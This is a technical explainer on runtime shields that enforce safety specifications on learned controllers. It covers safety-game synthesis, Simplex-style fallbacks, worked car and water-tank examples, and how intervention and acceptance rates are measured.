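# Runtime shields for learned controllers: how they enforce a specification and what their interventions cost

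## Learned controllers, specifications and the shield between them

A runtime shield is a verified component between a learned controller and the system it steers. The shield passes on every command that is compatible with a stated specification and replaces or rules out the others. Engineers use shields when a neural network controls something that can do damage, such as a road vehicle or a drone, and nobody can prove that the network will always behave acceptably. The idea predates modern neural networks, and several fields arrived at it separately, each with its own vocabulary.

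### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical or software system being controlled the *plant*. The plant's *state* is the set of quantities that determine how it will respond to whatever happens next. At each time step, a *controller* reads the state and sends the plant a command. The plant then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the command and *disturbances*, which are influences such as wind that the controller does not choose. Engineers call the command an input because it goes into the plant, so "controller input" means the command sent at one time step, not the sensor readings the controller receives.

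*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The controller's command opens or closes the inflow valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the exact rates are the disturbance. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, which is a reason to learn a controller instead of designing one.

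For plants with continuous quantities, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop as

x_next = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is the state, F describes how the plant moves by itself, u(x) is the command that the network computes, B describes how the command acts on each part of the state, ε is a disturbance from a known set, and δ is the length of the time step. Since ε can take many values, one state and one command lead to a whole set of possible next states, and a proof of safety has to cover all of them.

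Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually models the loop as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of states, actions (the commands), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, so a learned controller is a policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. When the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the intended cell with probability p, and the wind pushes it into a building with probability 1 − p. A penalty for collisions does not ensure that the learner avoids risky routes. In one of the article's experiments, the learner without a shield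 chose the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, which had a relatively high risk of a crash. A designer who wants a guarantee against every possible wind drops the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent.

### Why engineers verify a small component instead

The direct approach would be to prove the network itself safe. Such networks are commonly built from rectified linear units, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. To prove a property for all possible sensor readings, a verifier may have to consider each unit in both modes, and the number of combinations doubles with every unit. *Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. It also presented an early solver, which proved several properties of networks intended for use on board aircraft,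 each with 300 of these units.

Tools have improved much since then, largely by computing bounds on graphics processors and splitting the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". Most of that progress also concerns networks in isolation. In a control loop, the network's command changes the state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. The verifier therefore has to unroll the loop over many time steps, with a copy of the network in each, and early overestimates grow in later steps. Akinwande and colleagues improve considerably on earlier methods, but they report that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.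 *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) deals with motion planners that have millions of neurons, whereas verification by reachability analysis, which encloses all the states that a plant can reach, worked for controllers with hundreds. The paper leaves the planner unverified and has a small, verified tracking controller follow its plans.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses a sorting problem to explain the reasoning behind such solutions. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she cannot verify. She lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The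 output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the method is practical because checking one sorted list is far easier than proving a sorting program correct.

A command to a plant is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether the command is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the plant would still be within its stability margin after executing the command. The check rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the complex controller's other commands without establishing that they are right.

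Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that, with this division of labour, the safety proof does not become harder as the unverified controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. This may be the most important advantage for a network that is retrained every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

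### Safety specifications

A *specification* is a precise statement of which runs of the plant are acceptable, a run being the sequence of states and commands over time. Shields mostly enforce *safety specifications*. What defines these is that every run that breaks one does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. "The tank never overflows" is a safety specification, because a log that ends at the moment of overflow is enough to prove the violation. So is a rule that protects the tank's valve from wear: whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, and with time steps of one second, this rule reads

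G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the formula means that whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it stays open for the two steps after that.

"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a *liveness* property rather than a safety specification. A finite log is never enough to establish a violation, since the drone might still arrive. A shield therefore has no clear moment to intervene, and any intervention may be premature. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty, because "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety specification.

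A shield has to keep the plant in the *safe set*, the states from which some choice of commands can keep satisfying the specification whatever the environment does. A state can satisfy the specification now and still be outside this set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no command can now prevent the crash. The commands that keep the plant in the safe set make up the allowed set.

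### The parts of a shield

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a shield into a monitor that measures how safe the current state and proposed command are, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback takes effect. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter has all three parts, although its unverified controller is a human pilot. The monitor continually projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. The fallback is one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. Auto GCAS starts this manoeuvre when the projected path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly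 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The simplest rule for intervening is a switch, which executes the proposed command unless the monitor signals danger, and then executes the fallback controller's command instead. Switching back and forth between the two controllers can make the plant jerk, so some designs keep using the fallback until a separate release condition is met. Others search for the permitted command closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother behaviour but takes more computation.

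Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, defines a shield as a function that takes the states so far and a proposed command and returns a command, such that every resulting run satisfies the specification, no matter which commands are proposed. Ehlers adds a soft requirement that the shield return the proposed command unchanged in as many situations as possible. Without this requirement, the definition would admit useless shields. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis*, discuss a traffic-light controller, for which a component that always shows red to both roads would be safe. They therefore also require minimal interference, meaning that a shield never changes a command of a controller that already satisfies the specification.

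Ehlers's function describes a *correcting* shield, which receives a finished proposal and overrides it if necessary. A *restricting* shield acts earlier, by giving the learned controller a list of permitted commands. In the software toolkit *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this list is a mask with one true-or-false entry per action, which the shield recomputes at every step. Restriction leaves the choice among safe commands to the controller, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Correction works with any controller, including one that has finished training, but it needs a rule for choosing the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues let the controller rank commands, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A restricting shield rejects no proposals, so an acceptance rate is informative only for correcting shields.

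### Origins

In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham published a theory of supervisory control for plants that generate discrete events, such as a machine starting or finishing a job. Their supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, but it cannot force any to happen. It keeps the plant within a specification while leaving it as much freedom as possible. A restricting shield works in much the same way.

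The Simplex architecture addressed a more practical problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The standard protection, several identical computers that vote, did not help. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect, and a faulty upgrade to a majority made the whole system fail. Simplex instead pairs a new, complex controller with a simple, trusted one that behaves differently but meets the same safety requirements. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the approach on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws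 from the older 747. The more sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses a deep-learning component as the complex controller.

Bloem and colleagues introduced the term "shield" in 2015, when they proposed generating shields automatically from a few critical properties for hardware too complex to verify. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program or delay its actions until they proved safe. A circuit can't wait, so the shield has to correct an output in the same time step, without information about later steps. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI conference paper. Their shield is also active during training, when the learner tries actions before it has learned their effects.

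Control engineers meanwhile developed the same kind of component under the names "safety filter" and "run time assurance", mostly for vehicles and robots whose motion follows differential equations. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists several techniques in this tradition, including control barrier functions, which limit how fast the plant may approach the edge of the safe set. These filters use different mathematics from shield synthesis, but they have the same position in the control loop and the same purpose.

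### What the guarantee rests on

If a shield's proof is sound, the entire system is safe with any learned controller, even a badly trained or malicious one.

One condition of the guarantee is that the model of the plant, which may be coarse, includes everything the real plant can do. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield as the winning strategy in a game against the environment, and the shield wins that game as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. If the model allows 2 litres per second to flow into the tank and 3 ever do, the proof no longer covers what follows. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shielding methods typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, and that this is seldom true in practice.

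The specification also limits the guarantee, because a shield enforces only what the specification states. The traffic-light shield of Bloem and colleagues prevents two green lights at once, but it would allow a controller that never gives the farm road a green light. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

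Ehlers notes that a deployed shield needs perfect sensing of the system's state, although a different kind of model can partly relax this requirement. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their error. If an F-16's navigation unit has failed, a recovery manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the requirements for Auto GCAS forbid a manoeuvre when a supporting subsystem has failed.

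Finally, the shield has to run correctly and on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) observes that a Simplex system is safe only if the check and the fallback controller execute correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either of them voids the guarantee, even if the proof is sound. The monitor must also signal a problem early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching. A shield that solves an optimisation problem at each step needs a fallback for when the solver finds no answer.

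## How a shield decides which commands are safe

A shield needs the safe set to check commands at run time, and designers usually compute it before the plant starts running. If the plant has finitely many states and the specification tolerates no violations, a short algorithm finds the set exactly by treating the control loop as a game.

### A game against the environment

In each round of the game, the controller picks a command, and the environment then picks the next state from those the model permits after that command. A state is *bad* if a plant in that state has already broken the specification. The environment wins if the plant ever enters a bad state; otherwise the controller wins. The game treats wind or traffic as an opponent because a command that is safe against the worst response is safe against every other response too. Computer scientists call this a *safety game* and call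 the safe set its *winning region*.

The algorithm starts with a set that is usually too large and shrinks it:

1. Take all states that are not bad, and call this set W₀.
2. Remove every state in which no command is certain to lead to a state in W₀. Call what remains W₁.
3. Do the same with W₁, then with W₂, and so on, until a round removes nothing.

In symbols, each round computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : for some command u, every possible next state lies in Wᵢ}

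One round is rarely enough, because removing a state can leave its neighbours without a safe command. The algorithm always ends, since every round except the last removes at least one state. The final set W is the safe set. It is a *fixed point*, meaning another round would not change it. The allowed set in a state s consists of every command after which all possible next states lie in W.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation as growing a set of dangerous states outwards from the bad ones. In one cell beside a building on its drone grid, flying north and flying east can both end in a collision, so the first round marks that cell as dangerous. Later rounds add cells further away, from which the wind can force a collision in two or three steps. If the plant's initial state is dangerous, no shield can guarantee the specification, and the designer has to weaken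 it or change the plant.

### A car approaching a wall

In an example small enough to solve by hand, a car is d metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed v, where both are whole numbers. At each step, the controller changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1 to a new speed v', which cannot be negative, and the car then moves v' metres. The car may reach the wall (d = 0), so the bad states are those with negative d. A top speed keeps the number of states finite.

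W₀ contains every state with d ≥ 0. The first round keeps a state if some command leaves the car on the right side of the wall. Braking is the best option, since it moves the car only v − 1 metres, so a state survives if d ≥ v − 1. To survive the second round, the car must also get through the following step, in which it can brake to v − 2. The condition becomes d ≥ (v − 1) + (v − 2). At speed 4, the required distance rises from 0 to 3, then to 5 and then to 6, where it stays, because the car can stand still after that. In general, a state is safe exactly when

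d ≥ (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

The right-hand side is the car's shortest braking distance.

The shield allows a command if it leads to a safe state. A command that sets the speed to v' leaves the car at distance d − v', and this has to be at least v'(v' − 1)/2. Adding v' to both sides gives the condition

d ≥ v'(v' − 1)/2 + v' = v'(v' + 1)/2

At v = 2 the new speed can be 3, 2 or 1, for which the minimum distances are 6, 3 and 1 metres. The allowed sets follow directly:

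| Distance at v = 2 | Allowed commands |
|---|---|
| 0 m | none (the state is not safe) |
| 1 or 2 m | −1 |
| 3, 4 or 5 m | −1, 0 |
| 6 m or more | −1, 0, +1 |

When the car is 5 metres from the wall, the shield rejects a command to accelerate. Accelerating would leave the car 2 metres from the wall at speed 3, and it needs 3 metres to stop from that speed, even with full braking.

In this version, the car's current state and the command fully determine its next state. Now suppose the road may be icy, so that a moving car can slide up to one metre further in any step. The same calculation gives a minimum distance of v'(v' + 3)/2, and the three values at v = 2 rise from 6, 3 and 1 to 9, 5 and 2. The shield enforces these larger distances even on dry days, because the model allows for ice at every step.

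### Why a check of one step protects the whole run

At run time, the shield only checks whether the proposed command is in the allowed set for the current state. It does not simulate the future, but a short proof shows that the guarantee covers the entire run.

Suppose a run starts in W. The shield executes only commands for which every possible next state is in W, so the second state is in W whatever the environment does, and by the same reasoning so is every later state. The algorithm left all bad states out of W at the start, so the run never reaches one, regardless of how the learned controller behaves.

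The shield also always has at least one command to allow. If some state in W had an empty allowed set, another round of the algorithm would remove it, but the last round removed nothing. In the car example, the car can always brake in a safe state, or stand still if its speed is 0.

The shield also interferes minimally, because any shield that guarantees the specification must reject every command that this one rejects. Suppose the shield rejects a command u in state s. Then u can lead to a state outside W, which is either bad or one that the algorithm removed. If the algorithm removed it in round five, for example, then for every command in that state the environment has a response that leads to a bad state or to one removed before round five. By repeating this, the environment can force a bad state within five steps, whatever commands follow. A controller that satisfies the specification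 against every behaviour in the model therefore never proposes a command that the shield rejects, so the shield never changes its commands.

A controller that takes a risk does not satisfy this last condition, even if no harm would have followed because no wind happened to blow, so the shield overrides it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example, there is a state where closing the valve leads to failure only if the water level then falls. The level might stay where it is, but the shield still has to forbid closing the valve. Their proof of minimal interference shows how this depends on the model. For every command that the shield blocks, they construct a second plant that agrees with the model and with everything observed so far, but where the blocked command leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does afterwards. The shield is therefore the least intrusive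 one for all plants that fit the model, but if the model is coarse, it may block commands that are harmless on the actual plant.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses the term *maximally permissive* winning strategy for the rule that permits every command in the allowed set, because that rule includes all other winning strategies. The paper derives both restricting and correcting shields from this strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a correcting shield can take its replacement commands from any winning strategy and remain minimal, so a designer can choose replacements for comfort or speed.

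Under absolute safety, where the tolerated probability of a violation is zero, a shield can make every controller safe and leave every safe controller's commands unchanged. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) restates this result and proves that for any tolerated probability strictly between zero and one, there are plants for which no shield can do both.

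### What goes wrong with a shorter check

A shield that skips the game and rejects a command only if the next state could be bad can intervene too late. For the car on a dry road, this check permits every new speed up to d. At 3 metres and speed 2, it lets the controller accelerate to 3. The car is then at the wall with speed 3, and even braking takes it 2 metres past the wall. The check now rejects every command, but the crash became unavoidable when it allowed the car to accelerate.

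Looking a few steps further ahead does not solve the problem. Checking k steps past the proposed command is equivalent to stopping the algorithm after k rounds, and a car with a top speed of 30 needs 29 rounds. With 28, the check still accepts a state in which the car is 434 metres from the wall at full speed, although it needs 435 metres to stop.

A bounded search can still be useful when the whole safe set can't be computed. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used one for Atari games in a 2021 paper, and it required only the game emulator. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield, which searches a limited number of steps ahead, made the agents safer overall in experiments. The proof above does not apply to this shield, because a danger may lie just beyond the search limit.

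A shield can also intervene too late in a digital circuit. Bloem and colleagues describe a circuit whose output should match its input. A mismatch leads to an intermediate state that is not yet an error, and the next input determines whether an error follows. A shield can change the circuit's outputs but not its inputs, so a correction in the intermediate state comes too late. The shield has to intervene one step earlier, when the circuit is about to leave the winning region.

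### Specifications with memory

The algorithm sorts states into safe and unsafe, so a state must include everything the specification refers to. For "the tank never overflows", the water level is enough. If the valve must also keep its position for three seconds after each change, the state must include the time since the last change, because closing the valve at 50 litres may obey or break the rule depending on when it opened.

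An *automaton* supplies the missing memory. It is a machine with a finite number of states that reads the run step by step and changes state to record what matters for the rule. For the valve, it records the current position and how many more steps the valve must stay there (two, one or none). This gives six states, plus an error state that the automaton enters if the valve moves too early.

The designer then takes the product of the automaton and the plant model. Each state of the resulting game is a pair, such as "50 litres; open, one more step to go", and both parts advance at every step. A pair is bad if the automaton is in its error state. This turns a rule about the past into a rule about the present state, so the algorithm works unchanged. It computes an allowed set for each pair, so the shield has to run the automaton alongside the plant to track the current pair.

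For the complete tank specification, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a game with 602 states. Solving it produced thresholds that do not appear in the specification. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the level has to stay below 100. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in while nothing flows out. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres and the tank must not run dry.

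### The first synthesised shields

The 2015 method of Bloem and colleagues needs no model of the plant. Their shield reads a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects the outputs. In their traffic-light example, two rules need no memory: the two roads never have green at once, and both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield for these rules consists of three logic gates. Under the third rule, green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. Enforcing this rule takes an automaton with three states.

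When a specification depends on past outputs, a shield built only from that specification cannot always determine which automaton state should follow a correction. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller gives green to both roads. The shield can correct this by keeping green for the farm road alone or by giving red to both, and each correction puts the automaton in a different state. One solution is to assume that one of the permitted outputs was intended and to continue from both states until later outputs rule one out.

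Bloem and colleagues proved that an optimal shield in their framework never changes an output before a violation has become unavoidable. Their practical version is the *k-stabilising* shield, which may change outputs for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If the controller makes a second mistake during this recovery period, the shield goes on enforcing the specification but no longer limits its changes. Tracking several automaton states at once is expensive. If the automaton for the enforced rules has r states, the time to construct the shield grows in the worst case as

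k² · 2^(2r) · r²

The experiments show this growth. The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to construct, and it corrected two bugs that the researchers had planted in a controller, changing the output only at the steps where the errors occurred. For a bus arbiter, the component that decides which device may use a computer's bus, constructing a shield took 0.1 seconds for one property and 242 seconds for a set of four. Three of the nine sets they tried were unfinished after an hour. The researchers argue that the critical properties of a real system are usually far simpler than these sets.

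The bus test also showed that an intervention can leave a controller with a wrong record of what happened, unless the controller gets feedback on which command the plant received. A bug made the arbiter start a data transfer too early, and the shield blocked the start. The arbiter then behaved as if the transfer were under way, while the shield waited for one to begin. Their states matched again only when the arbiter had finished the supposed transfer.

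Alshiekh and colleagues added the plant model, which lets a shield account for physical dynamics such as inflow rates. They proved that their shields enforce the specification, always leave at least one command and interfere minimally. They tested the shields in four simulated settings: a robot on a grid, a car driving around a block, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. Constructing a shield took at most two seconds in the cases where they report a time.

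A shield's model can be small. In the car test, the learned controller was a neural network that read the car's position and heading in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, while the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car never crashed with the shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without it. In Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the learner's performance. All four tests used simulators whose rules the authors knew, so they do not measure how hard it is to write a correct model of a real plant.

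### The cost of larger state spaces

An efficient program keeps a list of removed states so that it does not have to go through every state in each round. For each state on the list, it removes the commands that could lead there. When a state has no commands left, the program adds it to the list. The program removes each command in each state at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game.

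The computation takes time linear in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. Five quantities with 100 possible values each give ten billion states, and ten give 10²⁰. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may demand far more. One remedy is to leave out of the model everything that doesn't affect safety. For example, a shield that prevents drone collisions can ignore the drone's destination, even though the learned controller needs it.

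Rules with memory multiply the number of states again, as Cano and colleagues show for vehicles. Their model records only positions. Speed is then the difference between the last two positions, acceleration depends on the last three, and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, depends on the last four. A limit on the k-th of these derivatives is a rule about k + 1 consecutive positions. The shield has to remember k of them, because the possible next position completes the sequence, and the authors prove that for k of two or more, some games cannot be won with less memory. For a model with |S| positions and |A| commands, the computation takes time in the order of

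|S|^(k+1) · |A|

in the worst case. This can be improved by solving the limits in order. If a sequence of positions already makes it impossible to respect the speed limit, the program can discard it before it considers acceleration.

How much it helps to solve the limits in order depends on the limits. Cano and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop with a one-minute timeout. On a grid of 40 by 40 positions with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the textbook method took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory, while solving the limits in order took 1.4 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes. On a grid of 540 by 120 with a fourth limit, only the ordered method finished, in 24 seconds, after discarding about 90 percent of the candidates early. When they raised the top speed and loosened the limits, the ordered method could no longer discard any candidates in the early stages, and none of the methods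 finished in time.

If position and speed vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, so the designer first has to group them into cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a grid and then solves the game over its cells. A finer grid gives a more precise shield but takes more memory, so the tool compresses the shield into a decision tree.

### Specifications that compare numbers

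The classical methods also require specifications built from true-or-false statements, such as "the valve is open". Many requirements instead compare numbers, such as a commanded speed and a measured distance. Engineers can translate these requirements by hand, dividing the numbers into suitable ranges. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) automate the translation in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. Their specifications use *linear temporal logic modulo theories*, which extends the notation for the valve rule with comparisons such as y ≤ x. A "theory" here is a set of rules for one type of data, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers.

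In their main example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. The specification is

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9, and if x is at least 10, the current y must not exceed x. There are infinitely many inputs and answers, so nobody can list all the states of this game.

The method replaces each of the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x with a true-or-false variable. These variables are not independent. If x is below 10 and y is above 9, for example, y ≤ x cannot be true. The method therefore groups the values of x by the combinations that the controller can still bring about:

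- If x is at least 10, there are three: y is at most 9, y lies between 10 and x, or y is greater than x.
- If x is below 9, there are also three: y is at most x, y is greater than x but at most 9, or y is above 9.
- If x is exactly 9, there are only two, because no whole number is both greater than 9 and at most 9.

The environment now has three options instead of infinitely many, and the algorithm can solve the resulting finite game.

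At run time, the shield finds which group x belongs to and which combination the proposed y would produce. If the winning region permits this combination, the proposal passes. Otherwise, a constraint solver searches for a number that produces a permitted combination, and the designer can have it return the one closest to the proposal. In the paper's sample run, x is 5 at the fourth step and 10 at the fifth, where the controller proposes 11. The answer must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only possible answer. It leaves the four earlier proposals unchanged.

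Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the combined system satisfies the specification with any controller, provided the theory is simple enough for a solver to answer the questions that arise in the translation. The method covers linear arithmetic and several richer theories. Over 13 test specifications, computing the final output took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for an earlier method that handles only linear arithmetic on real numbers. This is fast enough to run at every step of many control loops.

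The translation can also make a shield override more commands than necessary. To save time, a designer may drop the group of inputs below 9 and treat them like 9. This is safe because the controller has fewer options at 9 than at any smaller number. But suppose that x is 0, the preceding x was at least 10, and the controller proposes 2. The answer breaks no rule, but its combination, "greater than x but at most 9", no longer exists in the reduced game, so the shield would replace it, perhaps with −1. Computing one winning strategy instead of the whole winning region takes even less computation, but the shield then rejects every answer whose combination differs from the strategy's choice, even if the answer is safe. Shields built in either way are as safe as the full version.

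## Acceptance rate, intervention rate and permissiveness

Two shields can enforce the same specification but leave a controller different amounts of freedom. Researchers usually measure this freedom by running the controller with the shield and counting the commands the shield changes. The count is easy to obtain, but it depends on the controller, the starting state and the length of the run as well as on the shield.

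### The intervention rate

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define the intervention rate as

IR = E[ 1(π(x) ∉ C(x)) ], with x drawn from the states visited under the shielded controller

Here π(x) is the command the learned controller proposes in state x, and C(x) is the set of commands allowed in that state. 1(…) equals 1 if the proposal lies outside C(x) and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average. To estimate the rate, an experimenter runs the shielded plant many times and divides the number of disallowed proposals by the number of time steps.

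The shield of Stolz and colleagues executes a command unchanged if it lies in the allowed set, and otherwise executes the nearest allowed command. The acceptance rate of such a shield is one minus its intervention rate.

The average covers the states that the plant visits with the shield active. Each correction changes the next state, and so changes what the controller proposes afterwards. The rate therefore describes the controller and shield together.

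### One car, several acceptance rates

The car approaching a wall shows how much the rate can vary. The car starts 10 metres from the wall at speed 0, and its learned controller proposes +1 at every step. As before, the shield allows a new speed v' if the distance is at least v'(v' + 1)/2, and it replaces a rejected command with the nearest allowed one.

| Step | Before | Proposed | Executed | After |
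|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m, speed 0 | +1 | +1 | 9 m, speed 1 |
| 2 | 9 m, speed 1 | +1 | +1 | 7 m, speed 2 |
| 3 | 7 m, speed 2 | +1 | +1 | 4 m, speed 3 |
| 4 | 4 m, speed 3 | +1 | −1 | 2 m, speed 2 |
| 5 | 2 m, speed 2 | +1 | −1 | 1 m, speed 1 |
| 6 | 1 m, speed 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 m, speed 1 |
| 7 | 0 m, speed 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 m, speed 0 |

The shield accepts the first three commands, so an experimenter who stopped there would report an acceptance rate of 100 percent. By the time the car comes to rest, the shield has accepted 3 of 7. The controller then keeps commanding acceleration into the wall, and the shield holds the car still. After 100 steps the acceptance rate is 3 of 100, although neither the controller nor the shield has changed.

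Engineers sometimes test a shield by letting it check commands without changing them. In this example, the car in such a test reaches the wall at speed 4 in step 4 and crashes in step 5. The shield would have rejected the commands at both steps, so the acceptance rate is 3 of 5. This is higher than the 3 of 7 in the run without a crash because the crash ended the test before the controller could propose more bad commands. The rate from such a test includes states that the shielded car never visits, so it does not estimate IR.

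Now suppose the designer requires the car to stay at least two metres from the wall. Over the same seven steps, the shield accepts only the first two commands, an acceptance rate of 2/7, and the car comes to rest in step 6.

The rule for choosing replacements also affects the rate, even if the allowed sets stay the same. In step 6 of the table, the shield could brake to a standstill instead of holding the speed. The car would then stand one metre from the wall, and the shield could accept the next proposal to accelerate, which would make the rate 4 of 7. Choosing the allowed command nearest to the proposed one therefore leads to more interventions here than choosing one further away. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) also use the nearest command in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, but they note that it isn't guaranteed to be best in the long run and call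 the selection of replacements an open problem.

The same shield can have any acceptance rate, depending on the controller. For example, if a controller always proposes 0, the car never moves and the shield accepts every command.

### Counts, sizes and shares

A count of interventions means little without the number of steps. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares a shield with another safety method and lists between 241 and 1,354 shield interventions per configuration, each over 200 runs. That is an average of 1.2 to 6.8 interventions per run, which would be rare in runs of 5,000 steps and frequent in runs of ten. The count also depends on how often the controller sends commands. Half a second of braking by the shield counts as 5 interventions at ten commands per second and as 50 at a hundred, although a passenger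 would notice one braking manoeuvre in both cases.

The number and rate of interventions don't measure how large the corrections are. In the table above, the shield intervenes four times and changes the command by 2, 2, 1 and 2, a total of 7. With the two-metre margin, it intervenes five times, but the changes are smaller on average (1, 1, 2, 2 and 1). They also total 7, because in both runs the proposals sum to +7 and the executed commands sum to zero, since the car starts and ends at rest.

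The *share of states or commands* that a shield allows doesn't depend on any controller. For distances from 0 to 10 metres and speeds from 0 to 4, 45 of the 55 states are safe without the margin (82 percent) and 35 with it (64 percent). But this share depends on the region the designer chose to model. If the road is 100 metres long, the shares rise to 98 and 96 percent, and the two shields look almost the same, although they still differ near the wall, where the difference matters. Heck and colleagues measure permissiveness by the share of allowed actions and report it next to the probability that the shielded system stays safe.

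### When the two rates do not add up to one

The formula for IR counts disallowed proposals. Some shields also override allowed ones, and then acceptance is lower than one minus IR.

This happens when a fallback controller keeps control for several steps, as in designs with a separate release condition. Suppose that the learned controller makes two disallowed proposals in 100 steps, and each time the fallback controls the plant for ten steps, including the one that triggered it. If the learned controller's other 18 proposals in these periods are allowed but differ from the fallback's commands, IR is 2 percent, but the plant executes only 80 percent of the proposals. Some systems do not run the learned controller while the fallback is active. In this example, it would then make only 82 proposals, of which the plant would execute 80, so the acceptance rate per proposal would be 98 percent.

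A restricting shield rejects no proposals, so its acceptance rate is always 100 percent, however few commands it permits. *Towards Responsible AI* makes restricting and correcting shields comparable by counting a restricting shield as interfering wherever the controller might pick a forbidden command if it could choose from all commands. To measure this, an experimenter has to query the controller a second time with every command available. The result may mean little if the controller was trained with only the permitted commands available, because its training then never included the outcomes of forbidden ones.

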